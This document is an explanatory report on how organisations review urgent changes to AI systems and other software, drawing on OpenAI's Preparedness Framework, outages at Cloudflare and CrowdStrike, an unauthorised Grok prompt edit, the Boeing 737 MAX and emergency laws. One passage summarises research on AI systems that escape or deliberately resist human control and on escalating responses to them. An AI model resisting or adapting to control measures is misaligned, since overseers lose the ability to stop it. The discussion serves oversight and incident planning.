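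The clause sets no time limit, and its example is a slow emergency. The testing team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models and forecasts that the risk from hacking will become critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI halts work on the model until it has safeguards in place. Six months is enough time for many full reviews, so the example offers little guidance to staff who must act within an hour.

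Other parts of the 2023 framework were more useful for that. Leaders could decide without the advisory group, which could not "filibuster". A chief executive could use this bypass to keep a model running as well as to stop one. The framework also called for safety drills at least once a year, so that staff could practise default responses to foreseeable emergencies and test whether those responses would withstand commercial pressure.

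OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as revised in April 2025, keeps the fast track. It repeats the clause almost word for word, but says only that "we" can request a fast track, whereas the earlier version let the testing team request one. Leaders can still decide without the advisory group. OpenAI made the drills a lower priority because it preferred to test its safeguards continuously. Continuous testing can reveal a weak safeguard, but it doesn't give executives practice at deciding within an hour.

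Few emergencies would qualify for the fast track. The 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot's bad advice about chest pain would probably fall well short of that, and so would GPT-4o's flattery.

For models with high levels of dangerous capability, the security rules in OpenAI's framework require a formal process in which staff authorise, document, test and approve every change to the company's systems before making it. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and the process should include rollback procedures. The rules contain no shorter route for emergencies, so if staff followed them literally, even a rollback would have to wait for approval.

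The fast track may soon change, because OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking abilities. For someone on call, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts is more useful than the fast track because it sets a deadline.

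### Approving actions in advance

IT departments faced this problem long before AI companies did. Many send ordinary changes to a committee that meets on a schedule, and urgent ones to an emergency change board, a smaller group that can meet at short notice. This faster review suits a new fix but is less suitable for a rollback, because in the model an hour spent gathering the board loses 100 units and saves at most 50.

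A company can review rollbacks and small stops in advance by deciding who may take each action, on what evidence and within what limits. For example, an on-call engineer who has reproduced the dangerous advice once might be allowed to switch on the prepared chest pain message, but not rewrite it, or to restore any version from the past month that has the latest security fixes. During the emergency, the engineer then only has to check that these conditions are met.

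Customers can also agree to restrictions in advance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers use contracts to establish which restrictions they may impose, which leaves less to argue about during an incident. Their scenario about a campaign against a small country's government combines preparation with an expedited review. The company has a playbook, but the security team's manager still calls an emergency meeting with the head of security before limiting customers' prompts. The company has already listed the safety-critical customers it will exempt, so the meeting doesn't have to consider every customer separately.

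*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different levels of deliberation for catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control. Some would be accidents, such as automated systems competing for electricity faster than people can intervene. For these, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic measures that operators prepare in advance and can quickly reset, like a halt in stock market trading. They work because the danger ends once the systems can no longer affect one another. But an AI system that deliberately resists control can adapt to each measure, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of escalating steps, with people deliberately authorising each one. The most extreme steps include shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction.

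Few people would want a machine to take that last step automatically. But the proposal is hard to apply in the first hour of an incident, when responders may not know whether a system is malfunctioning or resisting them. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. It is easier to judge how much damage the response could do. Pausing one agent for ten minutes does little harm whether the agent is hostile or broken, so a company can approve the pause in advance for both cases.

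Advance approval can also go out of date, because old versions lack security fixes and unused switches may fail. In the model, a rollback should lose its exemption from review once its chance of going wrong rises above 4%. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but a company can let each approval expire after, say, three months unless someone has retested the action.

### A second approver and a review afterwards

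The lightest form of expedited review is approval by one other person. Suppose a colleague can check a change in ten minutes and catches 30% of bad ones. For the new fix at 100 units an hour, the expected loss is about 542 units, which is worse than with the one-hour review but much better than with none. For the rollback, it is about 52 units, compared with 50 for no review. A company that wants two people involved in every emergency change can therefore require this with very little added loss, provided the second person can be reached.

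This requires a second person on call for each shift, since finding someone at midnight can take longer than the review. The approver should also test the change independently, for instance by asking the altered chatbot their own questions about chest pain. If they only read the engineer's explanation, they are likely to miss what the engineer missed.

The company also has to decide what happens when the second person doesn't answer. It is reasonable for the engineer to go ahead alone with a stop after five minutes, but under the same rule a new fix would go out unreviewed whenever somebody slept through a call. It would be safer for the engineer to use a pre-approved stop or rollback and hold the fix until someone can review it.

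Skipping review is easier to accept if a review always follows, as some emergency laws require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law, is less strict. OpenAI commits to investigating the cause, scope and impact of safety incidents, but says only that it "may" hold a retrospective on the lessons "if needed", and gives no deadline. Its internal response plan may be stricter.

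A fixed deadline is better, because people who believe that a change worked have little reason to recheck it. A company might require someone outside the product team to review every bypass within two working days. The reviewer would check whether the emergency was real, which would discourage staff from using the emergency route to avoid the queue. If nobody has reviewed a new fix by the deadline, the company should remove it and return to a safe fallback, since just removing the fix might bring back the original fault. Companies' published policies seldom make clear who would do this work. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

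How much a later review can save depends on how quickly a bad change does its damage. Suppose a bad fix does its 5,000 units of harm evenly over ten days, and a full review after two days catches 80% of bad fixes. Each bad fix then does 1,800 units of harm on average, so the expected harm from skipping the first review falls from 750 units to 270. Adding a one-hour review beforehand lowers the expected harm to about 235 units, if the later review is equally good at catching the faults that the first one missed. A filter that wrongly blocks some answers does its damage gradually like this. But if a fix deletes customer records as soon as it runs, a review two days later can't restore them, so someone else should check the fix first, even at midnight.

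## What has gone wrong when emergency changes skipped review?

Companies that test new software for weeks often let staff change its settings in seconds. A setting seems less risky than new code and is usually the quickest thing to change in an emergency. The security companies Cloudflare and CrowdStrike each caused a large outage by changing a setting everywhere at once. A chatbot's system prompt is also a setting, and in 2025 someone at xAI changed one without the required review.

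### Cloudflare's off switch, December 2025

In the first week of December 2025, a serious flaw became public in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall inspects the data that visitors send to its customers' sites. To protect as many customers as possible, engineers wanted it to inspect up to 1 MB of each request instead of 128 KB. Cloudflare (2025) published the sequence of events on 5 December, the day of the outage:

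1. Engineers began releasing the larger limit gradually.
2. They noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle it. Nobody needed the tool just then and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they decided to turn it off.
3. They used an off switch meant for faulty rules. It reaches every server within seconds, with no staged rollout.
4. The switch had worked in earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But nobody had ever used it on a rule whose job is to start a second set of rules. The software skipped the second set, as intended, then looked for its results, found none and returned an error.

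The affected customers account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries, and nearly every request to their sites failed. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the change. They reversed it 21 minutes later, and the reversal took about a minute to reach the whole network.

The engineers skipped the staged rollout when they turned off an unused test tool. The alerts came so quickly that a five-minute trial on 1% of servers would probably have exposed the fault, as long as some of those servers ran the older software that contained the bug. Waiting would have done almost no harm, because turning off the tool was not urgent. The urgent change was the larger limit, which the engineers were already releasing gradually.

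Cloudflare had made a similar mistake on 18 November, when an automatic update to its AI system for detecting bots went to the whole network at once and caused an outage of more than two hours. The company then planned safer rollouts but had not finished the work by 5 December.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks after the second outage, sets out the company's fixes. Cloudflare concluded that being able to change its whole network almost instantly is useful but "rarely necessary". It also found that its access controls had slowed recovery from both outages by keeping engineers out of tools they needed. Some internal systems had gone down along with the network.

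By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished this work. Most settings now go out in stages, and the system reverses them automatically if problems appear. Where possible, software that receives a setting it can't read keeps the last one that worked. Emergency access, which Cloudflare calls "break glass", lets certain staff give themselves extra permissions temporarily. Only a handful of people used to have it, and it worked for few tools. The company built backup ways into 18 key services and practised using them in a drill with more than 200 staff.

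One of the planned improvements caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new program meant to remove blocks of internet addresses when customers asked. A bug made it request the full list of blocks instead of only those awaiting deletion, and it started removing them all. The change had passed code review and testing, but nobody had tested the program running on its own. Because it removed the blocks gradually, an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of them, a quarter of the total. Some customers still waited more than five hours for service because the program had also deleted their configurations, which staff had to restore.

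### CrowdStrike's fast channel, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company released new versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent instructions for spotting new threats through a faster channel. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), an automatic checker validated each of these updates before release, but the company did not release them in stages and customers could not delay them.

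At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update through this channel that crashed the Windows computers receiving it. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed, and at first somebody had to repair each of those by hand. About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

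CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. This type of update had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. In every test and every earlier update, the 21st field accepted anything, so the program never looked up its value. One of the instructions released on 19 July required a specific value in that field, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The checker had passed the update because it was also built for 21 values.

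CrowdStrike had relied on the checker, a stress test in March and four earlier updates of the same type that had worked. Cloudflare's off switch also had a good record. Both failures came with the first use under conditions that hadn't come up before. A company that approves emergency actions in advance should write down what each one has worked on. An engineer who has used a switch ten times to turn off a chatbot's web search can't assume it will safely turn off the chatbot's safety filter.

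The damage spread well beyond CrowdStrike's customers. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) checked from outside whether hospitals' systems were responding, and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services found to be down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but some took more than two days. The measurements don't show how many patients were harmed, since some hospitals may have had ways to keep working.

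CrowdStrike released the update "as part of regular operations" to gather data on possible new attack techniques, not in response to an emergency. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that such updates went out 10 to 12 times a day. The company had built the channel to respond to threats quickly but also used it for routine work.

CrowdStrike now releases these updates to successively larger groups of machines and pauses after each group to look for problems. If the first group had included 1% of the machines that crashed, and the company had noticed the crashes before continuing, the update would have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), a CrowdStrike executive's statement to Congress, reports that the company also hired two outside firms to review its code and release process.

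Customers can now delay the updates too. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* quotes Meyers's warning that customers who wait don't get the latest information about threats. If a new attack spreads in two hours and a staged rollout takes six, the last machines to be updated are unprotected when the attack reaches them. CrowdStrike could shorten the pauses between stages for updates that respond to an attack already under way, and keep them long for updates that only gather data.

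### Grok's instructions, May 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on X, Musk's social network. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its system prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then told users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa even when they had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. VentureBeat reprinted xAI's statement, in which the company said that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes.

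There was no emergency here either. But if an on-call engineer can rewrite a chatbot's instructions alone at three in the morning, so can anyone else with the same access. In both cases, one person edits a few lines that affect everyone using the product, and access controls can't check the motive, which is the only difference between them.

xAI announced two main remedies. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, so whatever controls it had after the first incident did not prevent the second.

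The new checks may have worked better. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and users accused the company of tilting the chatbot to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). xAI later reversed changes to the prompt after Grok gave racist responses, according to The Decoder. Nothing in these reports suggests that a lone employee bypassed review to add the July instructions, and xAI more likely approved them.

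Checks against unauthorised edits can't stop a change that the company's leaders want. Publishing the prompt helps more, because outsiders can object to the wording itself instead of guessing at it from the chatbot's answers. But readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok is using, and a company can also train a chatbot to give different opinions without changing the prompt.

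### How often are fixes wrong?

Companies seldom publish a report on an emergency change that worked, so we can't tell from incidents like these how often such changes fail. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to four large operating systems, including Linux and a commercial system. Of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release, at least 14.8% to 24.4% were wrong and affected users. The cost model assumes a 15% chance that a new fix is wrong, which is near the bottom of that range.

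Fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when several parts of a program run at once, were the most error-prone, with 39% of them wrong. Almost half of all wrong fixes were serious enough to cause problems such as crashes, corrupted data or security holes, according to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a software blog's summary of the study. The summary attributes these mistakes to tight deadlines and a narrow focus, since developers and testers check that the reported bug is gone but don't look for side effects elsewhere.

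Yin and colleagues also found that 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved. On-call engineers are often in that position, because the person who wrote the faulty part is off duty. However, the study covered fixes in general, not just urgent ones, and many of the wrong fixes had passed review.

Financial firms report much lower failure rates. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed more than a million technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Over 33,000 of these were emergency changes, and on average 1.5% of them caused a new incident. The rate was 1.6% for all changes and 3.8% for major ones.

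This doesn't prove that haste is harmless. The firms usually shortened their checks on emergency changes rather than dropping them, so 1.5% is the failure rate after some review. The FCA also suggests the rate may look low because staff already had an incident open for the original problem, so a new fault might not have counted separately. A fix can also be wrong without causing anything a bank would record as an incident. The figures from Yin and colleagues are probably a better guide to newly written code, while the FCA's cover a mix of changes, many of which may have been simple.

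In *Hot Fixing in the Wild*, Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues (2026) used three small language models to find urgent fixes in more than 61,000 GitHub projects. The strictest model picked out 37 proposed fixes, and the researchers agreed with it on every case they checked. About 30% of those fixes included changes to tests, compared with 54% of ordinary fixes. The urgent fixes had slightly fewer reviewers on average (1.8 against 2.3), yet maintainers accepted 70% of them, compared with 45% of ordinary ones.

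AI agents wrote some of the urgent fixes, and fewer people reviewed them. In the largest of the three selections, the 41 fixes by agents averaged 1.1 reviewers, compared with 2.1 for fixes by people. The engineer who asked an agent for a fix may therefore be the only person who reads it. The agents' fixes were more likely to include changes to tests, which may partly make up for the lighter review. The comparison is rough, because when Hanna and colleagues checked a sample of this model's choices, they disagreed with about half. They also did not track which fixes later failed, so the lighter review may have done no harm.

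### Governance risks and the cost of safeguards

Firms have an incentive to call ordinary changes emergencies, and some in the FCA's sample may already be doing so. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes in the sample, but almost 20% at some firms. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records, which staff can often open without the usual authorisation in an emergency. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 records this way. That many emergencies is unlikely, so the ordinary permissions were probably too narrow for the work.

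A company with ten bypasses a month can easily review each one afterwards. A hospital where staff opened patient records 50,000 times would need more than 4,000 hours to check every case at five minutes each, so it could check only a sample and would miss some abuse. These reviews may also make engineers hesitate in a real emergency. If a large share of bypasses are ordinary work, the company should ask whether its normal review is too slow.

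Emergency access also tends to be limited to a few people. This limits how many people can abuse it, but everyone else has to wait for them, as Cloudflare's engineers found. Giving more people access speeds up repairs but creates more accounts for an intruder to steal. Requiring a second approver for new wording, but not for a rollback, reduces that danger. At xAI, such a rule would have blocked the May edit if the software had enforced it.

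Approval can become a formality, however. The FCA found that the boards reviewing major changes approved over 90% of them, and some had not rejected a single change all year. A board that never rejects anything gives little reason to believe it would catch a bad change, though staff may have submitted only well-prepared ones. Organizations can test approvers by planting mistakes, just as they can use test alerts to test the people who review alarms, but some staff will resent it.

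Records of emergency changes are often poor because the person making the change is busy with the emergency. Outsiders learn even less; Engadget notes, for example, that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved in the Grok edit. As with a stop, the company needs a protected record of each change, and the tool that makes the change can write that record automatically. Cloudflare now requires its teams to use a company-wide change log.

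But the log can fail in the same outage the engineer is trying to fix. If the tool can't run without the log, nobody can make the repair. If it can, an intruder could disable the log and then make unrecorded changes. A sensible compromise is to allow stops and reversions without the log, as long as someone records them by hand, and to hold new wording until the log is back.

The hardest misuse to detect is a change that has a plausible safety reason but also serves the company. Suppose the company behind the medical chatbot also sells sleeping pills, and the chatbot has started warning people about the pills' side effects. A manager who thinks the warnings are exaggerated could call them medical misinformation and ask the on-call engineer to block them that evening. Someone could also call criticism of a politician misinformation and ask for it to be blocked the week before an election. Governments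 can misuse safety labels too.

Limiting the emergency route to stops, rollbacks and prepared messages would prevent the manager from writing a reassuring answer about the pills, but it would also prevent an engineer from quickly writing a useful instruction for an unforeseen danger. The limit wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the manager could still ask the engineer to stop all answers about sleeping pills, and the company allows stops without review.

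Publishing every emergency change would make this harder to hide. Customers would see that a company selling sleeping pills had blocked questions about them, and could ask why. But publishing a filter also shows attackers which words to avoid. The company could delay publication until it has fixed the underlying fault, but then an election might be over before anyone learned that the company had blocked political criticism. An outside auditor who sees each change immediately, in confidence, could object sooner. The company would have to pay for someone who is available at night and give them enough independence to complain.

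## What has gone wrong when review was only made faster?

In the Friday night example, if the chatbot passes a colleague's fifty test questions about chest pain, the colleague and the engineer will feel fairly sure that the new instruction works. But a chatbot that still gives dangerous advice to one person in 20 would pass this test about 8% of the time. At 60 questions an hour, it would give dangerous advice to three people every hour. The engineer might also stop watching for mistakes because the instruction has been reviewed.

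AI companies seldom publish what happened after a hurried review. Aviation and medicine offer better evidence because investigators count crashes and researchers can track the harm drugs do after approval.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had misreported the angle at which the plane was meeting the air. In response, MCAS, software that Boeing had added to this model, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for permission to leave it out of the flight manual, and the FAA had agreed.

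The fullest account of the FAA's response is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is severely critical of both the FAA and Boeing. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that listed warning signs and told pilots to respond with an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which part of the tail moves without a command. Airlines could keep flying the plane while Boeing rewrote the software.

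The directive resembled a new instruction to a chatbot. The FAA could issue it quickly, but the directive left the faulty part running and relied on somebody to follow it correctly under pressure.

The FAA's list of warning signs was almost identical to one Boeing had already sent to airlines. The agency's draft had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA deleted the reference, later explaining that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. The directive also required no new training. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which made the problem slower to diagnose. Reviewers who start from somebody else's proposed fix often improve its details without asking whether a different fix would be better. The similar lists suggest, but don't prove, that this happened at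 the FAA.

### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 planes, even with the directive in force. An FAA board in Seattle reviewed the estimate on 11 December. The agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the plane keep flying.

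The decision looks less reckless when judged over the months it was meant to cover. If all 4,800 planes flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 plane-years, where a plane-year is one plane flying for one year. About 400 planes flying until the end of July would total roughly 250 plane-years, so the estimate implies about a 3% chance that another MAX would crash before the fix arrived. That is still very high for an airliner, but an official could have accepted it more easily than a prediction of 15 crashes.

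Even the 3% depended on an assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. If the true figure had been one in ten, the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about one in four. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react in about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

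The plane's record should also have raised doubts. When the Lion Air plane crashed, airlines had been flying the MAX for 17 months and had about 240 of them. If the fleet had grown steadily, the planes had been in service for a combined 170 years or so, with one fatal crash. The gap between one crash in 170 years and one in 9,600 years was a good reason to check the assumption about pilots before relying on it, even though a single crash can be bad luck and the Lion Air pilots did not yet have the directive.

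### Who could have stopped the plane?

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later confirmed to committee staff that the agency had decided the software changes could wait. He said he had relied on his team and was not familiar with the details of the crash estimate. He also had not known about Boeing's simulator test. The committee could not establish which of the FAA's senior leaders had known about the estimate.

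Responsibility was therefore spread across several groups. Boeing's engineers knew about the slow response in the simulator, and the Seattle board knew the predicted number of crashes. The official who later recommended grounding the fleet did not know the details of either. Each group could reasonably have believed that another was deciding whether the plane was safe enough to fly.

The wait also kept getting longer. On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the fix might take about six weeks. The FAA's estimate was July. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes between the two crashes, so each week of waiting exposed more passengers than the week before.

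Giving reviewers more time would not necessarily have helped. In January 2019 the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing began a fuller review of MCAS. In a draft dated 8 February, it found that Boeing had not broken any rules. The office was checking whether Boeing had complied with regulations, but a plane that complies can still be dangerous. The FAA never finished the review. An employee opened and printed the draft on 11 March, the day after the second crash.

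The FAA had already decided that a fix was necessary, but it was not yet in place when that crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killed 157 people. By 12 March regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the plane, but the FAA said that evening that its data gave no basis for doing so. The next day Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths, and described a part found in the wreckage which suggested that MCAS could have been active. Bahrami then told the acting head of the agency that they needed to ground the fleet.

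The FAA had required evidence before it would ground the plane. Under a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts, the people who wanted to keep flying would have had to show that flying was safe. They could hardly have shown that in November, when the only remedy was a procedure that nobody had tested on ordinary pilots facing this fault. Grounding the fleet then would have cost Boeing and the airlines a lot of money and disrupted many trips, but passengers could have flown on other planes.

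### Drugs approved close to a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs under deadlines because patients may die waiting for one that would have helped them. But a deadline can make reviewers think more about finishing than about finding faults.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. It found that the drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems once patients were taking them. The FDA objected to the data, and the researchers published a correction, so the study is better treated as a warning than as a measure of how much harm deadlines do.

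Another explanation is that harder decisions take longer. If a drug's trial results are worrying, its reviewers will ask more questions and are more likely to still be working on it when the deadline approaches. Such drugs might have caused more problems later even if nobody had hurried.

Still, a drug reviewer with two days left and three open questions may settle the easiest one and decide that the other two can wait until the drug is on sale. The pressure to do this depends on what happens if time runs out. If the chatbot's medical answers are already switched off, a reviewer who can't finish by midnight can leave them off until morning. But if the chatbot is still giving faulty answers, every extra minute does harm, and the reviewer has a strong reason to approve whatever fix is ready.

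### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

AI companies also face pressure to shorten reviews when there is no emergency. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and days for a newer model, o3. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and that they lacked resources.

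The comparison doesn't show how many faults the shorter tests missed. Testers may have reused methods from earlier models, and automated tests can check more in a day than people can. But some faults take time to find however many testers a company hires. If a technique for getting round a model's safeguards takes an expert two weeks to develop, five days of testing probably won't reveal it.

### Do more approvals prevent failures?

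Research on ordinary software suggests that requiring more signatures may not fix careless review. For *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed people who build and run software. Respondents whose organisations required a senior manager or an outside board to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

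DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which are more likely to break something. Large batches also make emergencies harder to handle. If a company releases 40 changes together and one is faulty, rolling back the release removes the other 39 as well.

These results are weaker than they first appear, for several reasons:

- DORA defined performance partly by speed, including how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users. A team that has to wait for a board will usually be slower, so the 2.6 figure doesn't show that its software breaks more often.
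- Respondents reported their failure rate by choosing one of six bands, and the lowest ran from 0% to 15%. An approval board that cut failures from 10% to 2% would not have changed the answer. The average rate among the financial firms that the FCA studied, 1.6%, is well inside that band.
- DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample may not be typical.
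- The survey recorded opinions at a single time. Companies with many failures may have added approval boards in response, in which case the failures led to the boards.

The questions also concerned approval in general. For example, DORA's *Survey Questions* includes an item on how strongly people agree that a senior manager must approve all significant changes. The answers are weak evidence about emergencies, when a company may follow different rules.

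Other research also suggests that the number of approvals matters less than how well people review. *The New Change Management*, from the analyst firm Forrester, reports that effective change management is strongly correlated with more reliable service, but that sending every change to a board is not. The FCA found that firms whose arrangements for governing changes had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents per change than firms with newer ones. Firms that released smaller changes more often also did better. The regulator suspected that many boards that approved nearly everything were coordinating changes without really checking them. None of this research was an experiment, so some firms may have had both better governance and fewer failures simply because they were well run.

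DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague who did not write the change should review it, with help from automated tests. It also advises companies to make their normal review fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies. This would remove the temptation to call ordinary work an emergency, and the on-call engineer would follow a process they used every day. An emergency change board may meet so rarely that its members have to relearn the procedure each time.

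AI companies can only partly follow this advice. A colleague and automated tests might check a new system prompt in 15 minutes, but a company can't learn that quickly how users will respond to it over a week. The company can run the quick checks before releasing an emergency change and continue the slower ones afterward, as long as someone is ready to withdraw the change.

### What a fast review has to keep

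One problem with expedited review is that the people who want the change usually control most of the information about it. The FAA, for example, had to decide about MCAS without Boeing's worst simulator result. Managers may also treat an approved change as safe and forget how little anyone checked.

A company can shorten a review a great deal, but it should keep a reviewer who did not write the change, does not stand to gain from its release, and gathers at least some evidence of their own. The FAA, for example, could have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator and triggered the fault without warning. It agreed to simulator tests only on 13 March, three days after the second crash, as part of planning pilot training for the new software.

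The reviewer also needs the authority to say no, and a tested fallback to switch to if they do. An executive who overrules the reviewer should have to do so in writing, under their own name.

Finally, the reviewer should write down why they approved the change, what the approval assumes, and when it expires. Two sentences are enough. In December 2018, the FAA might have written that the MAX could fly until July provided that 99 out of 100 pilots responded correctly to an MCAS failure. A reader would probably have asked how the agency knew they would. For the chatbot, the reviewer might write that the new instruction passed fifty questions in English, that nobody has tried it in Spanish, and that the approval ends at noon on Monday. Whoever takes over on Saturday morning can then start by testing it in Spanish.

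## Which laws let people act first and answer for it afterwards?

A pilot whose cabin fills with smoke has seconds to act, and US law lets that pilot break the flight rules without asking the FAA first. Nuclear plants and drug makers have similar permissions to act before an authority reviews the action, and the EU put two into its AI Act. The American rules mostly help people make something safer, whereas the European ones let public authorities start using an AI system that nobody has yet authorised.

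### Nuclear operators and pilots

Every US nuclear plant has a licence with detailed technical limits on how staff may run it. In August 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed letting staff depart from those limits in an emergency, noting that plants had been reluctant to take some emergency actions in the past (NRC, 1982). An operator who expects to be punished for breaking the limits may keep to them even as the reactor gets hotter.

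Under the resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), staff may take a reasonable action that breaks the licence if the public needs protection immediately and no permitted action that would protect people adequately is "immediately apparent". They must use an adequate permitted alternative if one is obvious, but they don't have to search every manual for one, which could take longer than the emergency allows. The current text is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

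A licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand, so the rule skips the regulator's approval but keeps a quick review inside the plant. It doesn't require the approver and the proposer to be different people, and the review may amount to one expert's judgement. The plant must also immediately notify the NRC of any event on a separate list of reportable events.

Sometimes obeying a nuclear plant's licence would force a shutdown that makes nobody safer. If the emergency rule doesn't cover the situation, the NRC can agree not to enforce the licence condition for a while, according to its *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*. The regulator then decides instead of the senior operator.

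The emergency rule is only a few lines long, but people can still be unsure what it requires. In 2008 the NRC proposed extra guidance, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. An AI company whose emergency policy is a short paragraph should expect its engineers to have questions and answer them before anyone is on call.

Pilots have more freedom under 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, they may deviate from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required", without anyone's approval. Because the deviation must be limited to what the emergency requires, smoke in the cabin may justify descending without clearance, but it doesn't excuse having taken off with too little fuel.

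After someone acts first, others soon regain some control. A pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015). The pilot files a written report later, and only if the FAA asks for one.

A pilot on board has a strong personal reason to get the decision right, because they are in danger too. The on-call engineer is more like someone flying a drone from the ground, with no such reason. The eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives drone pilots almost the same permission as pilots on board, so the FAA evidently doesn't consider personal danger essential to granting it.

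### Warnings on drug labels

Under the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, a drug maker must notify the FDA about every change to the conditions of a drug's approval. How long it must wait before making a change depends on the change. For manufacturing, the FDA reasoned that it should approve in advance any change that could significantly affect a drug's safety or effectiveness, but that a company can make a less risky change and notify the agency at the same time.

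Under 21 CFR 314.70(c)(6)(iii), a drug maker may add or strengthen a warning on a label before the FDA has approved the new wording. Other label changes generally need approval first. If doctors report that a drug has damaged some patients' livers, the maker can warn about it immediately and let the FDA review the warning afterwards. But the maker needs approval before deleting that warning, even if it later decides the warning was exaggerated.

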